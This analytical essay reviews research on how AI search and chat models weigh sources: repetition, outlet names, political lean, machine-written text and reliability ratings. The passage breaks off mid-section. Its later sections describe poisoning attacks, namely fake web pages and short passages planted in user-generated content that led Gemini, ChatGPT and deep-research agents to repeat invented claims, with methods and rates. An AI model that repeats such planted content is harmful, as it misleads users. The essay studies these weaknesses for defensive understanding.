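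People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A single repetition makes people rate a statement as more accurate, and can outweigh what they know about the source. In a search product, a model that responds to the amount of matching text can't tell three independent pages from one page and two copies of it.

Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a source, so naming sources does reduce it a little. Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better in the one small model they tried it on.

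### Real names

Invented sources show how a model treats a type of source, but search products retrieve text from real ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, on real news outlets, scientific journals and online shops. In one test, a model saw two versions of the same news story under different outlet names and had to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

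That test makes relying on an outlet's name look worse than it is. The two stories had the same content and the question was about standards, so the outlet was the only sensible basis for an answer.

Some of the preferences also suited the paper's subject. Models chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when its name was on a health paper, but only 19 percent when it was on a computer vision paper. A fixed ranking by fame would not produce this difference.

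Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its ordinary name and 53 percent under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models also drew different conclusions from an outlet's age depending on whether the text gave its age in years or its founding date. They respond to how a name or credential is written, and may not recognise that two descriptions refer to the same thing.

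Khan and colleagues then tested models on real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles and explain its choice. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the choices shifted with the names, so a right-leaning article did better under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the imbalance and sometimes made it worse.

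Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found the same tendency in citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and counted the citations to each side:

index = 100 × (left − right) / (left + right)

The index was positive for all five models, from 5.0 for a small Qwen model to 10.6 for a larger one, with GPT-4o at 9.2. An index of 10 means 55 citations of left-leaning outlets for every 45 of right-leaning ones, so the lean was consistent but modest. By removing and swapping the outlet names, the researchers traced the lean mainly to the names and not to the articles' content. The models could identify an outlet's political side almost perfectly from its name but did poorly when they had only the text.

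The 2025 study *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* reports that ChatGPT and Claude also attributed fact-checks mostly to outlets such as *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN. The pattern was less clear for Gemini, which nearly always named outlets not on the researchers' list.

The experiments on AllSides articles measured political leaning, not accuracy, so they can't show whether the models chose less accurate articles or whether the imbalance was a bias. Some of the imbalance would be justified if the outlets the models favoured were more careful, but not if both sides were equally careful.

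It is also unclear where the preferences come from. Khan and colleagues found that models don't simply favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of training text. Fox News appeared near it often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often but ranked high.

### Text written by machines

A page's style can also influence the choice, even when the page names no source. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, gave models two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which to recommend. GPT-4 chose the GPT-4 description up to 88 percent of the time. When choosing scientific papers for a literature review, it picked the paper with the GPT-4 abstract 77 percent of the time.

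To check whether the machine-written text was simply better, the researchers also asked human assistants to choose, without telling them who had written what. The assistants picked the GPT-4 version for 28 percent of the products and 60 percent of the papers. Better writing may therefore explain a good part of the result for papers, but for products the models favoured something that people did not. The human comparison was small, with 214 choices for GPT-4's product descriptions, and the assistants were not real shoppers.

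The true preference may also be stronger than these figures suggest, because GPT-4 chose whichever product came first about 75 percent of the time. Suppose a model picks the first option in 80 percent of cases regardless of content, and picks the machine's text in 90 percent of the rest. Since each text comes first half the time, the measured preference is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

or only 58 percent. These models are several generations old, however, and choosing a product is different from deciding which claim is true. Schuster and colleagues do cite earlier work in which models favoured machine-written passages when two passages contradicted each other.

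The search stage can add to the problem. Search models that compare meanings, such as RankEmbed, can rank a machine-written passage above a human one that says the same thing. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, a 2026 paper, traces this bias to training data. The passages labelled as relevant differed from the others in surface features such as fluency, and machine-written text differs from human text in similar ways. A search model can therefore learn to treat those features as signs of relevance. Changing the training reduced the bias, so it isn't inherent in the technique. Older systems that match words show no consistent preference for machine-written text, according to a 2025 paper, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*

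Models favour machine-written style, but they don't seem to favour text attributed to a machine. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. The models followed the experts' answers significantly more often, even when those answers were wrong. A machine-written page that cites human authorities, like the invented passage about Néma as the French capital, might benefit from both tendencies.

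### Do models that search and reason do better?

Most of these experiments make the model choose between two texts, often without letting it reason first. Schuster and colleagues measure the probability of an answer letter, and they acknowledge that other methods could give different results. A current search product can compare more pages, search again, or tell the user that the sources disagree. Schuster and colleagues also designed their invented facts to be equally plausible, so differences in plausibility could not offset the effects of source and repetition. On real questions, a model could reject a claim because it makes no sense.

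The objection that these tests understate how well current models perform is serious. In the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, reasoning made models give up fewer correct answers, though they still gave up many.

Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, came closer to the way an AI Overview chooses its sources. He gave small GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models the titles, addresses and short extracts of 7 to 10 search results and had them cite three. He ran 90 shopping queries in seven versions each, changing the prompt, the model or the order of the results. For 48 of the queries, at least one result received a citation in all seven versions. If a model picked three of seven results at random, the chance of that for any particular result would be

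(3/7)⁷ ≈ 0.003

and for at least one of the seven it would be just under 2 percent.

The choices clearly weren't random, but they weren't necessarily biased either, since a model that always found the three best results would be just as consistent. In Smirnov's example, a search for Starbucks gift cards, the model cited listings at Best Buy and Amazon every time and Starbucks's own page only twice. He takes this as a sign of a preference for resellers, but there was a good reason to skip the Starbucks page, because the extract from it consisted largely of the phrase "Carousel content with 3 slides".

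*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger test. In it, 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, searched the web for products, hotels and scientific papers. The models reasoned between steps, saw up to ten results at a time, and could choose several or search again. To separate the effect of the source from the quality of the item, the researchers compared items that met the same requirements and rotated every list so that each item appeared once in each position.

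All 12 models favoured some websites over others, and they largely agreed on which. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, chose items from Walmart about 24 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average site. This preference could outweigh suitability. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the typical model chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse item 2 percent of the time.

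A site's items might have had other advantages that the requirements didn't capture, so the researchers swapped the site names on pairs of items and left the descriptions unchanged. For shopping, a favoured name raised the selection rate by 27 points in GPT-5.6 Luna and 38.5 points in Gemini 3.7 Flash. For scientific papers, the effect was about 14 points in both models.

Reasoning models and newer models are therefore still influenced by the source's name. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences than the older ones. But choosing a hotel is a different task from deciding which of two pages is accurate, and Song and colleagues did not vary how often a claim appeared. The evidence that repetition can overturn the ranking of sources still comes from models that had to answer without reasoning.

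Song and colleagues also showed how a source preference can arise. They trained three small models to choose the more suitable of two products, each labelled with a made-up shop name. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80 percent of the training examples, the models went on to choose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time even when both products were equally suitable. When the name was on the better product in half the examples, they showed no preference. The name was useful evidence of quality in the first case, but the models kept relying on it when it no longer indicated which product was better.

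Missing information makes this worse. When a shopper set a price limit and a listing gave no price, some models justified choosing a favoured shop on the grounds that it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the shop's address had nothing to do with the price had less effect, changing the preference by at most 1.3 points. Instructions not to be biased had failed in much the same way with news outlets.

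## Can a model judge a source's reliability when asked to?

Most of the preferences described so far showed up in models' choices, without anyone asking the models which sources deserve trust. An obvious remedy is to have the model rate each source before it answers. This works only if the ratings are good and the model uses them. Some researchers argue that a language model can't judge reliability at all, however good its ratings look.

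### The case against machine judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make the general argument. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Judging whether a source is reliable means checking what it reports against the world, or against evidence about the world.
2. A language model only continues text, following patterns it learned from other text.
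3. Continuing text involves no such check.
4. So a language model does not judge reliability, even when its verdict matches an expert's.

To support the claim about continuing text, Quattrociocchi and his co-authors describe how models write one word at a time, picking each according to probabilities computed from the text so far. They conclude that nothing inside the model separates true sentences from false ones, since the same procedure produces both. They also divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in sights and social signals to weighing values, and find a gap between people and models at each. For example, a person can hear a threat in someone's voice, while a model that gets only the transcript may treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. They think letting the model search the web doesn't help, because it makes the system "more convincing rather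 than more knowing".

Knowing that a model picks each word from a set of probabilities doesn't tell us whether it checks claims, because that leaves open what computation produced the probabilities. A model that first checked every claim against a library would fit the same description, as long as its last step was to assign probabilities to words. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do anything that deserves to be called checking.

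Quattrociocchi and his co-authors call the resulting danger "epistemia", the feeling of knowing something without doing the work of judging it. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes it as a flaw in how people interpret models, because they take fluent wording as a sign of truth. For example, someone might trust the glue recipe because it appears in a tidy list of kitchen tips. But readers could make the same mistake with a system that checks its facts, so epistemia wouldn't show that models can't judge a source's reliability.

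### Six models and 2,286 news sites

Members of the same group had already tested models on news sites in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). They saved the homepage text of 2,286 English-language sites. NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites on accuracy, editorial standards and openness about ownership, rated 1,188 of them reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, then labelled each site. The prompt did not define "reliable" and gave no examples.

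The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rated reliable. Llama 4 Maverick called 35 percent of those unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32 percent. The website Media Bias/Fact Check, whose scale includes a middle grade, had rated 916 of the same sites. The models often got more than 90 percent right on sites with its highest or lowest grade, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the middle-grade sites unreliable.

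About half the sites in the test were unreliable, which makes a model that flags many sites look more accurate than it would if most sites were reliable. If a search drew on 1,000 sites and 100 were unreliable, a model with the study's best detection rate, 97 percent, and its worst false-alarm rate, 35 percent, would flag 97 unreliable sites and 315 reliable ones. About three in four of its warnings would be wrong, but of the 588 sites it passed, only 3 would be unreliable. A developer could therefore put a lot of trust in such a model's passes but very little in its warnings.

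To examine how the models reached their judgments, Loru and colleagues repeated the test with only the web address. Gemini's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. If a model does nearly as well without the page, it probably relies mostly on what its training text contained about the outlet. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely on learned associations and don't evaluate content.

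That description seems right, but it's a weaker criticism than it sounds. People also rely on reputation when they see the address of a well-known newspaper. This is usually sensible, except when a site is new or has changed hands, or when its reputation is undeserved.

The errors also had a political pattern. To compare outlets fairly, the researchers drew 40 from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. They tended to rate centrist and left-leaning sites as more reliable than NewsGuard did. The experiments on AllSides articles had found a similar lean but had no measure of accuracy. With NewsGuard's ratings as that measure, the lean is still there. Anyone who thinks NewsGuard itself treats right-leaning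 outlets unfairly would expect the true gap to be larger.

The models also listed words as the basis for each verdict. "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" came up often for sites they rated unreliable, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick emphasised "local news" for reliable ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in the training text, so models confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use the same vocabulary. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, Sapienza University's summary of the study, offers a slightly different explanation: academic and journalistic writing treats some political positions more critically, and models reproduce this. The study tested neither explanation, and the lists of words are weak evidence because a model can give plausible reasons that did not affect its verdict.

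### How did people do?

For the comparison with people, 50 volunteers without training in fact-checking each assessed six Italian news sites. They first chose five of six criteria and ranked them, then browsed each site's homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion and decided whether it was reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, with separate copies of the model choosing the criteria, fetching the pages, scoring them and giving the verdict. The comparison covers 27 sites because others blocked the software from fetching their pages.

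Gemini identified every unreliable site but again rejected many reliable ones. The volunteers were about equally likely to call a site reliable whether or not NewsGuard did. Gemini rejected 77 percent of the sites the volunteers considered reliable.

Gemini and the volunteers both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini usually put openness about ownership among its top three criteria, while the volunteers often put it last or left it out. The volunteers cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

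This is an odd argument against machine judgement. Nearly everyone ranked accuracy first, but after that the volunteers favoured tone and style, which a careful liar can get right. Yet Quattrociocchi writes in *Scientific American* that people check a doubtful headline against facts, past events and experience, and that models can't. Professional fact-checkers look at ownership. Gemini's criteria were closer to the experts' than the volunteers' were, and so were its verdicts on unreliable sites. Loru and colleagues think the volunteers probably interpreted "accuracy" by understanding the content while the model relied on learned associations, but the rankings can't show that. The volunteers also had only 15 to 20 minutes for the whole session, and one model represented all the others.

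A defender of the models could go further and say that users only need the models to agree with experts, just as people rely on smoke detectors without asking whether they understand fire. A process that differs from human deliberation isn't necessarily worse, and no test result could refute an argument that treats every success as mere simulation.

The process matters in practice because it helps predict where a model will fail. A model that relies on reputation and vocabulary should do well on famous outlets and badly where those cues mislead, and the rejected conservative newspapers fit that prediction. But the argument about process doesn't convincingly show that models can't judge reliability, at least without a definition of judging that the volunteers would meet.

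### True or false, ten times over

A model might also judge a claim directly, rather than its source. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 papers in marketing and management journals was true or false. They asked each question ten times in identical words and counted an answer as correct if it matched the paper's finding. GPT-3.5 got 76.5 percent right in mid-2024, and GPT-5 mini got 80 percent a year later.

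Guessing on a true-or-false question gives 50 percent on average, so they corrected for it:

(80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.60

The model therefore achieved 60 percent of the possible improvement over guessing. This figure is the "D" in the headline of Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*. HealthDay (2026) then reported that ChatGPT "scored 60%" on "a scientific or medical claim", although ChatGPT had answered 80 percent correctly and the hypotheses came from business journals.

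The correction itself is too kind, however. GPT-5 mini was right about only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the papers had failed to support. Even if it got every supported one right, it could reach 80 percent overall only if the share of supported hypotheses, s, was at least

s = (80 − 16.4) / (100 − 16.4) = 0.76

A program that answered "true" every time would have scored at least 76 percent. GPT-5 mini beat that by four points at most. In the case most favourable to it, the model said "true" about 96 percent of the time and the papers about 76 percent. Two unrelated raters with those habits would agree on 74 percent of the hypotheses by chance, and the correction becomes

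(80 − 74) / (100 − 74) = 0.23

The model could hardly distinguish the hypotheses that held up from those that didn't. That is a serious failing, but the test was also hard for reasons that have little to do with judgement. A hypothesis isn't false just because one study failed to support it, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge, and a sensible reader given only the sentence might also guess "true". GPT-5 mini was a small, free model, and larger models may do better. Still, it agreed with almost anything that sounded like a published hypothesis, whereas the models in the news-site test were too quick to reject.

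The model's inconsistency drew as much attention as its grade. HealthDay quoted Mesut Cicek as saying in the press release that in several cases the model had answered "true" five times and "false" five times. GPT-5 mini was right all ten times for 72.9 percent of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9 percent, so it changed its answer on only about 13 percent. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to repeat a question and compare the replies, which would expose the answers that change but make the consistently wrong ones look reliable.

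### Ratings that don't carry over into answers

Even accurate ratings would help a search product only if the model gave less weight to the sources it rated poorly, and several experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

Wan and colleagues also had their models, which are now old, rate how convincing each passage was on its own, from 1 to 5. These ratings barely correlated with how often the models sided with a passage when they also saw a conflicting one.

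Schuster and colleagues repeated the comparison with invented sources. They asked each model which of two sources was more credible, such as the Melvidra News Press or a man named Matthew Chen, and compared its reply with which source it favoured when sources of those kinds contradicted each other. Testing 15 pairings on 13 models gave 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the model had the same preference both times but expressed it significantly more strongly when asked directly. In 38, it significantly preferred one source when asked directly and the other when the sources conflicted.

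The reversals mostly moved unusual models toward the majority's preference. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were the only two that had favoured young people's claims over old people's, and both favoured old people when asked directly. Agreement between the models' rankings also rose from 0.59 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. When asked directly, models seem to give the conventional answer about who deserves trust, which can be quite different from how they treat a source's claims.

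Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with real news sites and 13 models up to GPT-5. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984. Then they told it what number a particular site gave and asked it to answer again. The site's number was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites varied in popularity and, separately, in reliability, which the study measured with a score that combines several rating systems.

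A model with good judgement should move further from its first answer when the site is reliable. It should also move further when the site's number is better than its own, which they measured as

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |site's number − truth|

Suppose the true number of pupils is 40, the model first answers 30, and the site says 80. The improvement is 10 − 40 = −30, so the model should keep its answer. If the site says 40 instead, the improvement is 10 − 0 = 10, so the model should change its answer.

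Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance on both counts. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at recognising a number more accurate than their own, but no better at taking the site into account.

The models may lack information about which sites are reliable, or they may have it and not use it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that the benchmark can separate these two failures. The news-site ratings suggest the second, since models of a similar age recognised most unreliable outlets when asked, although the two studies did not use the same sites. Having the models rate the site's reliability before they reconsidered their answers also helped, but only partly. However, a site's general record may have little bearing on a particular figure, since a partisan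 website can copy a World Bank statistic as accurately as the BBC can.

Turkish grammar makes it possible to test trust in a source without mentioning trust. A Turkish speaker reporting a past event chooses between a verb ending that presents it as fact (-DI) and one that marks it as hearsay or inference (-mIş). In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026), people used the factual ending more often when the source was credible. Gemma-3-27B did too under one form of the prompt, but in most models the effect was weak, absent or unstable.

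At least some models respond better when the prompt states a source's reliability as a number. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source described as correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. The paper's figures are the percentages of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
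| Claude | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |

Gemma's rise may be reasonable, since someone who is 70 percent sure of an answer has good reason to defer to a source that is right 90 percent of the time. The GPT model hardly reacted to the stated reliability. That protected it here because the source was always wrong, but it would make the model miss correct answers from a reliable source. Search results don't come with a reliability figure.

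### Impossible statistics

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) shows most clearly that models don't always act on what they can detect. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. Each model had to give one estimate. In some versions, one source backed its figure with a statistic that couldn't be right.

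For example, an analyst might report 75 percent from 2,400 customers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03. For a sample of that size, the interval should be about

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points wide. The reported one is 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. When Opus 4.5 reviewed that claim on its own, it caught the error every time and estimated the size of the discrepancy correctly.

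Inside the chat, this ability made little difference. Pradhan and Goley measured how far the dissenting source pulled the estimate away from the others:

pull = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others)

A pull of 0 means the model ignored the dissenter, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. In one case, the analyst dissented with an estimate of 49 percent, while the others estimated about 82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the analyst's interval was suspiciously tight, but then gave the analyst "significant weight" and estimated 52 to 55 percent. The midpoint of that range gives a pull of about 0.86.

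Across all six models, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of the method increased the source's influence by about 74 percent as much as adding valid statistics did. On the customer question, Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in only 15.4 percent of its reasoning, and it still endorsed the source in 65 percent of those cases.

Testing each claim on its own has a weakness, though, because the prompt asked for a statistical review and all six models then criticised every claim, including the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley therefore counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. The models nearly always caught the narrow interval, but the flaw in the marketing question was a p-value too small for the test to produce, and no model named it more than 23 percent of the time. A model that can't find a flaw when asked to review the claim separately can't check for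 it in the chat either.

Telling models to "think carefully" had almost no effect. A checklist that named the exact errors to look for made some models trust impossible statistics less, but it also reduced their trust in valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, though their figures for the strongest models look more selective. With the checklist, the pull of impossible statistics fell by 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.39 for Opus 4.5, while the pull of valid statistics fell by 0.04 and 0.18. They point out that the checklist is unrealistic because whoever writes it has to know the error in advance.

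They also tested two of the models, Qwen and OLMo, with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. When a claim stood alone, a probe trained on one subject could usually separate valid from impossible statistics in another, with an average score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. When the claims appeared in the chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56.

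This counts against the claim that nothing inside a model separates true from false, at least for this narrow kind of falsehood. But it also supports the worry behind that claim, because the signal was missing when the models had to combine sources, as search products do.

### Sources with a motive

A reliability rating describes a source in general, but a source that is careful about most subjects can still be dishonest about one it profits from. People take this into account. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how wary language models are of others who try to influence them, cites research in which people found a scientific study less credible after learning that a private company had funded it.

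A model has to recognise a source's motives before it can discount the source because of them. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) asked models and people to rate two good motives (duty and concern for others) and two bad ones (self-interest and intent to harm) as explanations for a whistleblower's actions. The models rated the good motives higher and the bad ones lower than people did.

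Probes of the models' internal activity suggested that the low ratings came from weak detection of bad motives, rather than from the models detecting them and leaving them out to be polite. For self-interest and intent to harm, the internal signal was as weak as the stated rating. For the good motives, the stated rating was higher than the internal signal. Strengthening the internal signal for a bad motive raised the ratings of both bad motives to the human level.

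A whistleblower may well have acted out of duty, so the models' ratings could be fairer than people's. But a model that underestimates self-interest has less basis for doubting a supplement seller's page about supplements. That may not make it more likely to rely on the page, because its stated judgments of motive may affect its answers as little as its stated judgments of credibility do.

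## How easily can a false page change an AI answer?

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He invented the contents, ranked himself first and put the article on his personal website. Within a day Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his claims, but Claude did not. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he was following up a tip about manipulating such tools.

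In most laboratory tests, researchers give the false text directly to the model, but Germain's page first had to come up in a search. Although his site normally drew very few visitors from search engines, the page had almost no competition. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's figures for searches on the topic were a flat line. Google gave the BBC a similar explanation, saying that data voids, which it had also blamed for the advice to eat rocks, can lead to poorer results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in these cases.

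That is a fair account of what happened. We can't judge from one joke on a subject nobody searches for how often AI answers go wrong on ordinary questions. Still, two companies' products repeated the claim, even though it came from a single page written by the man it flattered.

Lily Ray, a search consultant who worked with Germain on these tests, had got a similar result in January. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, she describes publishing a machine-written article about an update to Google's ranking system that never took place. According to the article, Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours an AI overview presented the update as real, and when she asked about the pizza, it connected the detail to Google's real trouble with pizza queries in 2024. ChatGPT repeated the story but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

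Many other sites link to Ray's blog, so she wondered whether its reputation had helped. Germain's little-visited site did just as well, which suggests that a page doesn't need much of a reputation when no other page answers the question.

### Google changes its policy

In May the BBC reported that people were using the same trick on more serious subjects. Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian report on the BBC's findings, mentions answers from Google's AI about retirement finances and answers that dismissed health concerns about supplements.

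On 15 May Google reworded its spam policy, which now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land (2026) notes that the change applies existing rules and adds no new ones. Google told reporters that it was only clarifying rules it already enforced, according to *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026). If so, those rules were already in force when Germain's article got through.

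Google's spam policy applies to pages based on their purpose, not their accuracy, so it doesn't cover a sincere mistake or, presumably, an eleven-year-old joke about glue. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, adds that manipulation is difficult to stop on the sites where it starts.

There have been some signs of improvement since then. Germain's article imitated lists in which a company ranks itself first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, by Ray's count, AI Overviews' citations of such lists fell by 38 percent. Of the AI answers that used one of these lists, 83 percent left out the company that wrote it. The new policy may not have caused the fall, since Google adjusts its ranking all the time. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026)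 reports that Mueller, who works at Google, was asked in October about using such lists to do well in AI search and said that Google's systems would eventually catch up.

### A short addition to an existing page

Someone who wants to change an answer may not need their own page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines what happens when a false recommendation appears on a page that AI systems already use. It covers deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations.

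The agents' many searches dilute a single bad page less than one might expect, because differently worded searches often return the same pages. The researchers put 176 questions in 11 topics, such as antivirus software, dating apps and local restaurants, to three open systems from academic research. User-generated content made up 17 to 23 percent of the pages the systems retrieved, and the same few of these pages kept coming up. In one system, a single product-comparison video came up for all 11 questions in its topic.

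Zhang and colleagues then emulated an attack without changing anything on the live web. They placed a program between the agent and the search engine. Whenever a search returned a chosen page, the program added a short passage recommending an invented product, restaurant or service. If no search returned the page, the agent saw nothing unusual. The chance that the final report names the invented item is therefore

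P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named, given that the page was returned)

The second factor was 38 to 51 percent, depending on the system. For the most susceptible of the three, the altered page came back in 60.6 percent of runs and the report named the item in 50.6 percent of those, so the overall rate was

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.31

or about 31 percent. That is still a lot for one short addition to one page.

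These figures have several limits. The researchers chose topics where people often rely on advice from strangers, so the questions don't represent everything people ask. They counted every report that contained the invented name, even if it expressed doubt about it. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the reports, and a stronger model might have included the name less often.

The researchers also didn't attack any commercial product, because they couldn't intercept its searches and thought it unethical to put false text on the live web. They could only examine which pages the commercial systems cited. Publicly editable pages accounted for 12.1 percent of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 citations in OpenAI's version. Google's system may be more exposed to false text, although a system can also read pages that it doesn't cite.

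The results varied widely by topic. When the search returned the altered page, the reports named an invented roadside-assistance company at least two-thirds of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more cautious about an unknown cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, publicly editable pages rarely came up more than once, perhaps because those searches mostly return health authorities and similar sites.

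After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities reported that people were planting text on them to influence AI answers. One of them, a forum on medical supplements, changed its moderation. The researchers then adapted 460 questions from such forums, mostly about substances that U.S. regulators haven't approved. With one altered page, the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist 10 percent of the time. (Simple filters didn't reliably catch the added text, as a later section explains.)

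### Planted pages that mostly failed

A test on real products gave more mixed results. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles from ordinary accounts on nine websites and tracked how ten AI search tools handled them. The tools were ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, "Google AI" and six Chinese products. The paper doesn't specify which Google product it tested, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.

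The articles covered an invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up names or numbers that the researchers could recognise if a tool repeated them. Before publishing, they checked that no tool already gave those details. They then asked every tool the same five questions about each topic every day for a week.

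Eight of the ten tools cited the invented protocol, but only three cited the articles on programmers and three cited those on the keyboard. For each topic, the other columns cover only the tools that cited it, starting from the day each tool first did so.

| Topic | Tools that cited it | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (62.9%) | 66 of 205 (32.2%) |
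| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (18.8%) | 3 of 85 (3.5%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36.4%) | 4 of 85 (4.7%) |

All these rates look high because they leave out the tools and days without a citation. The researchers collected 1,004 answers over the full week, or about 335 per topic if the answers were spread evenly. On that basis, roughly 39 percent of answers about the protocol cited an article on it, compared with 5 percent for programmers and 9 percent for the keyboard.

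A tool can also cite a page without presenting its claims as true. Perplexity linked to the protocol articles in 13 of 35 answers but repeated none of the planted details, while Grok linked to them in 30 of 32 and repeated a detail in 17. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were correct or convincing, so an answer that repeated a detail may also have warned about it.

A second test used ten more invented subjects, including products, foods and places. Nine of the ten led to at least one citation or planted detail, and about 29 percent of the 2,100 answers contained a planted detail. The success with the protocol was therefore not limited to one odd name.

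Publishing more articles didn't guarantee citations, either. In another test, 40 posts about a little-known place on a self-hosted site drew no citations in a week. DeepSeek cited none of the articles on the three main topics. Older cases were similarly uneven. The Decoder describes a parody scientific paper that mentioned "Kyloren syndrome", named after a Star Wars character. Google's AI Overview presented the syndrome as a real disease, but Perplexity didn't cite the paper, and ChatGPT's search identified it as satire.

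Once AI tools have started using a false page, deleting it may not stop them straight away. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after eleven days, but several tools still cited some of them over the next four days.

### Why gaps in coverage matter

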